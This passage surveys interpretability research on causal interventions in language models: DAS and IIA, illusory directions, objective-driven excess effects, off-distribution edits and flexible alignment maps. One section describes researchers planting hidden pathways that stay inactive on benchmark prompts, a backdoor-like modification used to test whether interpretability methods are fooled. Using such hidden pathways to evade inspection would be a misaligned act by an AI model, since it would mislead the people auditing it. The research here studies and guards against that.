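Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how a learned direction can produce the right output by a route that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

- h₁ = x, with an output weight of 0
- h₂ = 0, with an output weight of 2
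- h₃ = x, with an output weight of 1

The output is 2h₂ + h₃ = x, and only h₃ carries x to it. The neuron h₁ is disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The neuron h₂ is dormant because it is 0 on every input, although changing it would affect the output.

Suppose x is 1 on the base and 5 on the source, so copying x should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What we copy | Edited state (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Output |
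|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction mixes the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and projecting that difference onto the mixed direction adds 2 to h₁ and 2 to h₂. Since h₂ has a weight of 2, the output rises by 4. The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100%, even though h₃ keeps its base value and h₂ takes a value that no input produces.

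Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use that position to choose the other name. Layer 8 has an MLP, a small network that processes each token position separately, but it seemed to contribute little. The researchers trained one DAS direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it.

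They measured how much each swap lowered the network's preference for the correct name. A decrease of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it.

| What the swap copies | Decrease in preference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
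| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state are disconnected from its output. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. That part also distinguished the two name orders much better than the rest of the direction, which fits the pattern of the three-neuron network. For the residual stream, the researchers treated directions that the main name-copying heads do not use as disconnected, and removing them made little difference.

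The MLP result held on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain it. In the most telling check, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, although a random MLP cannot have learned anything about name positions.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In January 2024, several of the researchers behind DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They first showed that the neuron h₃ also fails the test. Removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along the remaining direction changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the swap keeps only 20% of its effect.

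By the same arithmetic, the mixed direction keeps 40%, so it scores as more genuine than h₃ on the test. Rescaling what is left to length 1 does not help, because both directions then become (0, 2, 1)/√5 and keep their full effect. The three-neuron network therefore illustrates the problem but cannot validate this test for it. The test has more information to use in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers instead of one. The comparison with the whole MLP state, which moved the preference slightly the wrong way, does not depend on the test.

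Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. They read an IIA of 4.2% as so low that the method failed to find anything. They add that a 50% decrease in preference can mean very little. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2 started from a strong preference, with odds of about 33 to 1. Halving that preference is a substantial effect for one component, and Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together would change the answer.

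A second experiment in the 2023 paper is weaker. It trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested the direction on the same pair. According to the reply, such a direction only has to make the network return one particular answer, so it supports no interesting causal model.

The two groups still disagree about what to call these effects. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". They see no reason to reject a direction for including some variation in the network's state that later weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-neuron network, because rotating the hidden layer turns the mixed direction into the one that carries x. They consider that reading implausible for GPT-2, because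 it would require combining activations from different components, and nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a direction.

As with the AND network, the answer depends partly on what the causal model is for. A dormant route matters for predicting the effects of edits but doesn't explain how the network answers ordinary prompts.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

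In November 2026, Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz gave a general explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They define the effect of a swap as the change it produces in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer.

Let Δ be the source's state minus the base's, and let w be the gradient, which gives the change in the log odds per unit change in each activation. If the log odds are roughly linear over the range of the swap, the whole-state swap has the effect w·Δ. Copying along one unit direction d has the effect

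e(d) ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

Now split the state into perpendicular directions d₁, …, dₙ. Their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ) ≈ w·Δ

One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

For example, suppose a state has two activations, A and B, and the log odds are 3A + 4B. Changing the variable under test changes A from 0 to 1, and B is 0 on both inputs.

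| What we copy | Change in (A, B) | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 3 |
| A alone | (1, 0) | 3 |
| The component along (2, 1)/√5 | (0.8, 0.4) | 4 |
| The component along (1, −2)/√5 | (0.2, −0.4) | −1 |

The variable is entirely in A, and copying A has an effect of 3. Copying along the direction (2, 1)/√5 has a larger effect, 4, because it also moves B, which the input never changed. Copying along the perpendicular direction moves B back by the same amount and has an effect of −1, so the two effects add up to 3. The −1 only undoes the first direction's change to B, though it is easy to mistake for a second mechanism that opposes the variable.

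The largest effect any direction can have in this example is 4. For a single pair, the maximum is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), reached by the direction that bisects the angle θ between w and Δ. This is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. Here cos θ is 0.6, so the ratio is 4/3.

In real networks the angle is much larger. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at the readout, the last layer's vector at the final token, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, at which swapping along the best direction has about 3.3 times the effect of swapping the whole state. At 90 degrees, under this approximation, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping along a direction midway between w and Δ still does. That midway direction has the same form as the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

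### Changing only the training objective

DAS normally minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer approaches 100%. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 80% on the source, a faithful swap should reproduce that 80%. But an edit that reaches 99% has a lower loss, so training favours it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this explains the excess by training single directions at the readout with different objectives but the same random starting points. They used 90 tasks and 14 models ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Only fixed final steps follow the readout, so swapping the whole state there gives exactly the output of the source run, and the correct size of the effect is known.

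| Objective | Median effect, relative to the whole-state swap |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00 times, depending on the model |
| Squared error, aimed at the source's log odds | Within about 3% |
| Matching the source's full output distribution | 0.91 to 1.06 times, depending on the model |

Directions learned with cross-entropy moved the output more than swapping the whole state did in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could do so. Since only the objective differed, this is strong evidence that most of the excess comes from the objective.

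The evidence did not support two other explanations. The first is that the base and source also differed in some other feature, which weakened the whole-state swap. In the benchmark's tasks on singular and plural subjects, for example, the noun changes along with its number. With new pairs that changed only the number, the excess was about the same. The second explanation is overfitting, but on RAVEL's test prompts, edits trained with cross-entropy moved the output more than the whole-state swap did in 223 of the 224 cases where this was possible.

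The distribution-matching objective comes from CDAS, a 2026 method by Bao and colleagues. They argue that maximizing the probability of one answer makes learned edits likely to overfit. CDAS makes the same kind of swap as DAS, but its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the output probability distributions of the edited run and the source run. An edit that makes the network too confident increases this loss. At the readout, the source run's distribution is nearly the ideal target, because swapping the whole state there reproduces it exactly.

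### The same excess inside the network

At an earlier layer, the vector at one token position usually carries only part of the difference between two inputs, so the full difference is no longer the right benchmark for its effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of the whole-state swap at each of 18,221 locations in six smaller models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than the swap at 16,489 of them.

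In one example, the network reads a review that says "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and must complete a sentence about the film. Copying in the whole layer 10 vector at "cherished" from a negative review produced 9% of the difference between the network's outputs on the two reviews, while copying only the learned direction there produced 86%.

Much of this excess comes from changes in attention. Repeating the swaps with all later attention weights frozen at their base-run values removed 58% of the total excess, while the whole-state swaps kept 90% of their effect. The learned direction can make the final position attend to the edited word much more than it does in either ordinary run, which gives information at that word an influence it did not have before.

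At 4,300 locations, DAS also had an effect where the whole-state swap had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers combined the whole-state swap with a swap at one other place in the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the full difference, but a map of DAS scores would still mark the locations as carrying the variable.

Changing the objective reduces the excess only if the new objective has the right target. A squared error aimed at the source's log odds produced nearly as much excess as cross-entropy, because it trained the edit at one location to account for the whole difference. The CDAS objective has the same problem, and at 3,720 locations it produced effects where the whole-state swap had none. When the researchers instead aimed the squared error at the effect of the whole-state swap at the same location, most of the excess disappeared.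 This shows that the size of a learned effect depends on its target, but not that the learned direction carries the variable, since many directions can have an effect of the same size.

### What the excess does to CausalGym's ranking

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares methods for finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks. A typical pair is "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", where the next word should change from "is" to "are". The score is the change in log odds that a swap produces, taken at the best position in each layer and averaged over layers. The models come from Pythia, a family of language models that differ mainly in size.

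In the version with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS scored 9.95, a linear probe 3.42, the difference between the two classes' average states 2.91, and a random direction 0.01. Arora and colleagues concluded that DAS was the most effective method, but because it can make a network produce arbitrary outputs, they repeated the test with arbitrary labels and subtracted that score. After this adjustment, the probe scored 3.79, the difference in class averages 2.85, and DAS 2.48.

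DAS also tends to score higher than a whole-state swap, with a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code exchanges the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat the whole-state swap in all 90 combinations of task and model size, and the other methods beat it in 76 of 600. With the code corrected, DAS still beat the whole-state swap on the 19 affected tasks, while probes and class averages came close to it.

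DAS's lead does not come from finding a better position in the sentence, because whole-state swaps did about as well at the positions where DAS scored best as at their own best positions. DAS's edits therefore move the output more than the network's own states do at the same positions. The benchmark is still useful for finding directions that control the output, but its main score should not be used to decide which method best locates a variable.

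Some published results above 100% are less certain. Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported that a single learned direction for sentiment reached 109.8% of the full effect, at a set of locations where swapping the whole state gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the experiment and got 114.7%, but with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%, which includes 100%.

### How a threshold hides the excess

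With two possible answers, a swap passes under IIA if the log odds of the predicted answer are above zero, no matter how far above.

Suppose that the log odds of the source's answer are −3 on the base and 2 on the source. A whole-state swap at the readout raises them from −3 to 2. A swap along a learned direction with three times the effect raises them from −3 to 12. Both swaps pass, although the second makes the network far more confident than it is on either input.

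The excess shows up in IIA when the network gets the source wrong. If the log odds of the right answer on the source are −0.5, the whole-state swap fails, but the learned direction may still pass. An IIA above the network's own accuracy is therefore a warning sign. At the readout, the median IIA of cross-entropy DAS was 96% to 100%, depending on the model, against 93% to 97% for the whole-state swap. DAS had an excessive effect in 1,103 cases, and its IIA was significantly higher than the whole-state swap's in 555 of them. In another 317, both swaps passed on every pair, so IIA could not show any excess.

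Discarding examples the network gets wrong makes this worse. At the readout, it leaves only pairs on which the whole-state swap passes, and on those pairs IIA cannot reveal that a learned edit moves the output more than the network does.

### A reporting check in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to a whole-state swap at the same location:

1. Measure the effect of the whole-state swap, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, also try it together with one other region of the same layer, in case the location works only in combination.
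2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. For the film review, the check gives these results, where 1 is the full difference between the two reviews:

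| Location | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 0.01 |

The check needs no training and at most five edited runs per test pair, so there is little reason to skip it. But a ratio of 1 does not prove that a direction is right. In the three-neuron network, the mixed direction passes the check because it has exactly the same effect as the whole-state swap.

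The check also works best when the base and source inputs differ only in the variable being tested. On RAVEL's pairs, or on multiple-choice pairs in which the letters also change, swapping only a correct part of the state can do better than swapping the whole state, as with a and b in the XOR-first network.

### Edited states outside the usual range

As in the AND network, a swap can create a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason to expect this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues also found edited states outside the usual range in language models, including in the boundless DAS experiment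 on Alpaca.

Leaving the usual range does no harm if the unusual part has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Their example has four inputs to a layer, k₁ to k₄, and three units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75k₁ + 0.25k₂ + 0.5k₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(k₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − k₃ − k₄)

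The network outputs "class A" if the sum of the three units u₁, u₂ and u₃ is positive. The states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit u₃ is 0 on all four states. A common way to turn a B state into an A state is to add the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This turns the first B state into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where u₁ and u₂ are 0 and u₃ is 0.5. The network now outputs "class A", but only because of u₃, which never contributes to that output on ordinary inputs.

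To reduce such cases, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss that pulls each edited state towards the average of ordinary states with the intended variable values. On Alpaca, a small weight on this term brought edited states closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA. In a small artificial network, directions trained with only this kind of loss also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues warn that keeping edited states closer to ordinary ones reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

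*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) shows how serious that limitation is. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to tell which successful edits depended on them.

DAS can rely more on a hidden pathway than on the network's usual route, though how often depends on the task and model. In one task, the network had to choose "he" or "she" for a person mentioned earlier. When the hidden pathways were easy to detect in individual neurons, DAS trained on the altered models relied mainly on them in 81% to 100% of its successes. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 8% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

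Distance from ordinary states did not identify these edits. On the pronoun task, successes that used a planted pathway were usually closer to ordinary states than genuine ones, perhaps because a small change could trigger the pathway. In a better test, Liu and Chen forced each MLP neuron in later layers back into the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the network's preference disappeared. This worked well when individual neurons had left their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

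They also tried penalizing unusual activity in later layers while training DAS on GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on the easily detected pathways fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, and the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The lower success rate is worth accepting for anyone studying how the network itself does the task, but the researchers have tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

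Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of ordinary methods' successes depended on neurons outside their usual range. This is consistent with the widespread excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, because much of that excess runs through attention, and the test by Liu and Chen covers only MLP neurons at the final token. The test also caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its usual range.

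### Which of these faults invariance pairs would expose

The effect of an edit along a learned direction depends on how far the base and source differ along it and on how moving the state along it changes the output. Invariance pairs mainly test the first. If the two inputs have the same component along the direction whenever they share the variable's value, the swap changes nothing and passes the invariance test, regardless of the mechanism through which it changes the output on sensitivity pairs.

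The mixed direction in the three-neuron network passes every invariance pair because the whole state is the same whenever x is the same on both inputs. Invariance pairs would expose the direction only if the disconnected neuron also carried something besides x. Suppose that h₁ is x + y, where y has no effect on the output. With x = 1 on both inputs, y = 0 on the base and y = 2 on the source, copying along the mixed direction adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂. The output changes from 1 to 3, when it should not change.

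In the example where the log odds are 3A + 4B, the inflated direction (2, 1)/√5 also passes every invariance pair if B is always 0. But if B carries a second variable, swapping in a source with the same A and a B higher by 1 raises the log odds by 2, when it should leave them unchanged. IIA records a failure only if the shift changes the answer, so it helps to report the change in log odds on invariance pairs too.

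Masked pairs may be better at detecting hidden pathways. If an edit uses a pathway that pushes the network directly towards "she", that push should occur even when the prompt asks about something else, and the edit would fail the test. An edit could still pass if its pathway feeds into the network's usual route early on.

These predictions follow from the arithmetic of the swap, but experiments have hardly tested them so far. In CausalGym, the variable differs between base and source in every pair. Makelov and colleagues included pairs with the same name order when they trained their GPT-2 directions, but training still found the suspect direction in the MLP. This suggests that invariance pairs alone do not prevent the problem, though they reported results only for pairs in which the order changed. The altered models built by Liu and Chen would allow a direct test, because we know which successful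 edits depend on a planted pathway. Nobody has yet run those edits on invariance and masked pairs to see how many fail.

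## Alignment maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS finds a variable by rotating the network's state, exchanging some coordinates and rotating back. But causal abstraction allows the alignment map between the network's state and the new coordinates to be any invertible function, however complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this much freedom, almost any network that solves a task can be aligned with any algorithm for that task.

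### A map that computes XOR itself

The AND-first network computes p AND r and q AND r, but never X = p XOR q. Aligning X with its hidden units gave an IIA of 75%. Suppose we add a layer at the start that only copies p, q and r, and use this map there:

(p, q, r) → (p XOR q, q, r)

The map rearranges the eight states that inputs can produce and leaves all other vectors where they are. To undo it, we take the XOR of the first two coordinates, which gives back p. Here is a swap of the first coordinate, with base (1, 1, 1) and source (1, 0, 0):

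| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Base in the new coordinates | (0, 1, 1) |
| Source in the new coordinates | (1, 0, 0) |
| Base with the source's first coordinate | (1, 1, 1) |
| The same state after undoing the map | (0, 1, 1) |
| Network's output | 1 |
| XOR-first algorithm's prediction | 1 |

All 64 pairs pass. After each swap, the layer holds an ordinary input whose XOR matches the source's and whose r matches the base's, and the network gives the correct output for that input. The XOR-first algorithm therefore gets an IIA of 100% on a network that works differently. The map computes the XOR, while the network still computes its two ANDs.

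Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. It computes whether the left pair matches and, separately, the final answer from all four objects. The circuit has no variable for whether the right pair matches, but an invertible map can create one by comparing the two values the circuit does compute. They use the example to ask whether the circuit really implements an algorithm that checks each pair.

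### The theorem and its proof

The XOR map relies on a convenient rearrangement of the inputs. The general proof uses a lookup table instead, which we can build for the same eight inputs:

1. Number the inputs from 1 to 8, and let the map send the state for input k to the point (k, k, k). Any one coordinate now identifies the whole input.
2. Copy the first coordinate from source s into base b. The result is (s, b, b), which no ordinary run produces unless s and b are the same. There are 56 such mixed points.
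3. Use s and b to look up the causal model's counterfactual output.
4. Find a network state that makes the later layers give this output and that no other point uses. Define the inverse map so that it sends (s, b, b) to that state.

Any causal model that solves the task can supply the answers in step 3, so the same network can be aligned with all of them. For larger networks, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer. They make five assumptions:

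- The inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can, even if the list never ends.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

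The first and third assumptions ensure that step 4 always has enough states, because a list of inputs gives only a list of mixed points, while a continuous region of states produces each output. The second assumption is needed because a map cannot restore information the network has lost. For example, the AND-first network's units u and v do not determine X, so no map at that layer can recover it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption if their arithmetic is exact.

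The last assumption matters because copying an input's state into itself changes nothing, so IIA can be perfect only if the network's own answer is right. But when researchers draw pairs at random from a large set, they almost never pair an input with itself. A map could therefore get a near-perfect measured IIA even on a network that cannot do the task.

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Gradient descent might not find it, and a lookup table would be useless for inputs it doesn't contain.

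### Experiments with three kinds of map

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and scored them on held-out pairs. They compared three kinds:

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks the best ones to swap.
- The linear map is the rotation used in DAS.
- The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits a vector in two and adds to each half a learned function of the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes the layer exactly.

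The first experiments used the equality task with two pairs of objects, on small networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. A second task had three pairs. If A, B and C mean that the first, second and third pairs match, respectively, the answer is true when (A and B) or (B and C). One causal model computes the two conjunctions and then combines them. The other computes B and "A or C" separately, then checks whether both are true. As with the XOR-first and AND-first algorithms, the two causal models always give the same answer.

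The trained networks were at least 99% accurate on these tasks. An edit that did nothing would score about 50% on the swaps.

| Causal model | Linear map | RevNet |
|---|---|---|
| Equality: both relations | Much lower in the third layer | Nearly 100% in every layer |
| Equality: left relation only | Much lower in the third layer | Nearly 100% in every layer |
| Equality: identity of the first object | About 50% | About 50% |
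| Three pairs: B, and "A or C" | The better of the two | Nearly 100% in every layer |
| Three pairs: "A and B", and "B and C" | Close to 50% in later layers | Nearly 100% in every layer |

With linear maps, the scores suggest which algorithm the network uses and where it stores each variable, but with a RevNet they no longer distinguish between the two causal models of the three-pair task or between layers.

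The theorem also covers the identity of the first object, even though the RevNet reached an IIA of at most 55% for it on the full training set. The networks had not discarded the object's identity, since 1,280,000 random inputs all produced different states. When the RevNet had only 1,000 training pairs to fit, it reached over 99%. It could memorize those pairs but was apparently too small to learn the required map in general.

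Sutter and colleagues then repeated the tests on untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps scored over 80% on the equality task, and the three-pair task gave similar results.

The result was more striking in the language model experiment, which used four sizes of Pythia, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduced two friends, such as Juana and Kristi, and ended just before naming the one who receives something, as in "Kristi gave it to". The variable was whether the giver was the first or second friend named. Only the two largest models learned the task, but RevNets reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of all four sizes. Training a map on the smallest of these models made no visible progress for several thousand steps before the loss suddenly dropped, so a researcher who stopped early would have reported a failure.

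### Why separate sensitivity and invariance scores do not help

Scoring sensitivity and invariance pairs separately shows when an edit does nothing or copies too much, but a flexible map has neither fault and can pass both tests. In the three-bit example, the XOR map passes all 16 sensitivity pairs, all 32 invariance pairs and all 16 masked pairs.

The alignment map is trained to reproduce the causal model's counterfactual output for every pair. For invariance and masked pairs, that output is the same as the base's original output. The lookup table in the proof stores the required output for each combination of base and source, so it handles all three classes of pairs in the same way. Adding invariance pairs, or a separate loss term for them as in multi-task DAS, only gives the map more entries to fit.

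Untrained Pythia models reached an IIA of 100%, so they must have scored 100% both on pairs where the causal model predicts a changed output and on pairs where it predicts no change. Separate scores would be more informative for the untrained equality networks, which reached 80%. They could have passed 80% of each kind of pair or, if the two kinds were equally common, all of the no-change pairs and 60% of the others. Sutter and colleagues report only the combined figure.

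### Penalizing complex maps

Since powerful alignment maps cause the problem, one remedy is to prefer simple ones. Researchers who used probes had the same problem, because a complex enough probe can learn a variable that the network never computes. To address it, they tested whether a probe could memorize random labels, plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and measured how many bits are needed to describe the labels with the probe's help. Sutter and colleagues note that the field never agreed on a solution.

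Plotting IIA against the complexity of the alignment map does provide some information. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA before training began and throughout it. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, which began to improve around training step 3,000. As the model learned the task, simpler maps could reach the same IIA.

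Turning this curve into a decision is much harder. Researchers have not agreed on how many points of IIA justify an extra layer in the map, and the ranking of causal models can depend on how we measure complexity. On the three-pair task, linear maps favoured the causal model with B and "A or C". But when Sutter and colleagues varied the width of the RevNet, even a very narrow one gave a nearly perfect score for the rival model with two conjunctions, while no width gave a perfect score for the first model in the second layer. A preference for simple maps could therefore support either causal model.

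A penalty can also reject a correct causal model if the network really does store the variable in a complicated way.

Another proposal is to limit the causal models instead of the maps. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls alignment maps "almost unconstrained" and suggests drawing hypotheses from established linguistic rules. This would avoid testing arbitrary algorithms, but two linguistic theories that predict the same sentences could still both score 100% under a flexible map.

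### New values and untrained networks

The RevNet scored perfectly on untrained Pythia models even when tested on new sentences, so ordinary held-out pairs did not expose the problem. However, the names in those sentences had also appeared in the RevNet's training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the RevNet no longer worked on the untrained model. On the trained model, it still scored perfectly, and the linear map scored reasonably high.

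This is the best evidence in the paper that some alignments reflect what a network has learned. The map for the untrained model had evidently learned facts about particular names. Alignments for an untrained model of Alpaca's size had also failed on new price ranges. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about which maps to allow are best studied together with generalization and prediction.

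But testing an alignment map on new values does not always reveal that it is too flexible. The objects in the equality task are random vectors, so nearly every test pair contained objects that were absent from the map's training data. RevNet maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks, probably because equality between two vectors is a simple enough rule for the map to learn in general. Generalizing to new names is harder because an untrained language model gives each name an arbitrary vector.

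A map's success on new values also doesn't show which of two algorithms a trained network might be using. The XOR map works on every possible input of the AND-first network, so no new values are left to test.

Comparing trained and untrained networks has a similar limitation. If a map scores 100% on an untrained network, its score on the trained one is no evidence of what training produced. A low score on the untrained network is harder to interpret, because training creates many features that can raise a map's score even if the network doesn't use them for the task.

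The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before it, so the untrained score is not a reliable lower bound. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' states may have become so similar late in training that inputs were hard to distinguish using the map. Subtracting the untrained score would give these models a negative score, which would provide little information about the causal model.

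### Restricting maps to linear ones

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps. They usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store variables along directions or in linear subspaces. We might expect this because each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a later layer can easily read a variable stored along a direction. A linear map also cannot compute an XOR or compare two objects, so if such a result appears along a direction, the network must have computed it.

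Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that represent variables non-linearly. These networks repeat sequences of symbols, and they store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, so symbols at different positions can share a direction. But as of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so an intervention can use a linear map to swap the representation as a whole.

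The evidence for the hypothesis is partly circular because, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, the many studies that found variables with linear maps assumed that any variable worth finding would be linear. Non-linear maps cannot test the hypothesis either, because they succeed even where there is no variable to find. Sutter and colleagues found it natural to favour the linear account of Pythia, since the linear map's score followed the model's accuracy, but they could not formally justify this preference.

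Even linear maps can produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a deliberately absurd causal model of English in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. Under this model, "The woman next to the counter" would be followed by "are". No competent language model follows this rule, but a linear map can make it appear that one does.

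A rotation measures the difference between base and source along one direction and adds it back along the same direction. A general invertible linear map can measure along one direction, c, and write along another, a:

h̃ = h_b + a (c · (h_s − h_b)), with c · a = 1

Let g be a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and n a perpendicular direction that controls the verb. We can choose c = g and a = g + 2n. Suppose masculine subjects lie within 0.05 of −1 along g, and feminine subjects within 0.05 of +1. Suppose also that all subjects lie at −2 along n, where values below −1 give a singular verb and values above 1 give a plural one. Copying from "woman" into "man" moves the state by about 4 along n, to about 2, so the verb becomes plural. Copying between two feminine subjects moves the state by at most 0.2 along n, so the verb does not change.

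The 2026 theorem generalizes this example. A suitable linear map exists if one direction separates the two groups of inputs, another controls the output, and the groups are compact enough. The factor, which is 2 in the example, must be large enough to move the state across the boundary when the groups differ, but small enough not to when they match. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

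In their experiments, they rotated the state as usual, applied an invertible linear map to just two coordinates, and then swapped one of them. This was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb in Pythia-1b. Unlike the mixed directions that Makelov and colleagues described, which use a dormant direction, this map can use one that is already active on ordinary inputs.

A researcher would never propose the gender rule, so that result is mainly a warning. The second case is the carry in two-digit addition, a variable from the *MIB* benchmark. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Sutter and colleagues examined the two coordinates at layer 20, where the map worked best. They moved the state to points across this plane and recorded how the answer changed. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving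 along the other raised or lowered the answer by 10. In ordinary subject–verb agreement, which they examined for comparison, the same direction separated the inputs and controlled the output.

Removing the plane lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this does not prove that Llama doesn't use the plane, but it makes it unlikely that the answers depend on a carry stored there. The same kind of map could also use the carry direction to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which does not happen in ordinary addition. Llama may still represent the carry in another form, perhaps a non-linear one, that the linear map missed.

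## What agreement at the output leaves untested

In the addition experiment, a learned map could make Llama behave as if a carry had changed, yet removing the plane that the map used barely affected the model's sums. IIA could not reveal this because it measures only whether an edited run produces the predicted output. It also doesn't test the causal model's other variables against the network, uses only values that some input produces, and rarely changes the parts of the network that should be irrelevant under the causal model. A causal model can be wrong in any of these respects and still get a perfect score.

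### Intermediate variables that nobody compares

Suppose the XOR-first algorithm has a second variable, W = X AND r, and its output is a copy of W. Suppose also that the XOR-first network contains a duplicate of its calculation, with separate copies of a, b and c, and that the duplicate's result, d, never reaches the output. On every ordinary input d equals W, so we might align W with d.

For the same base (1, 1, 1) and source (1, 0, 0), copying a and b changes the network's output from 0 to 1, as predicted, so the swap passes. In the causal model, W also changes from 0 to 1, but d, the network unit that supposedly carries W, stays at 0. All 64 swaps of X pass, although X has no influence on d.

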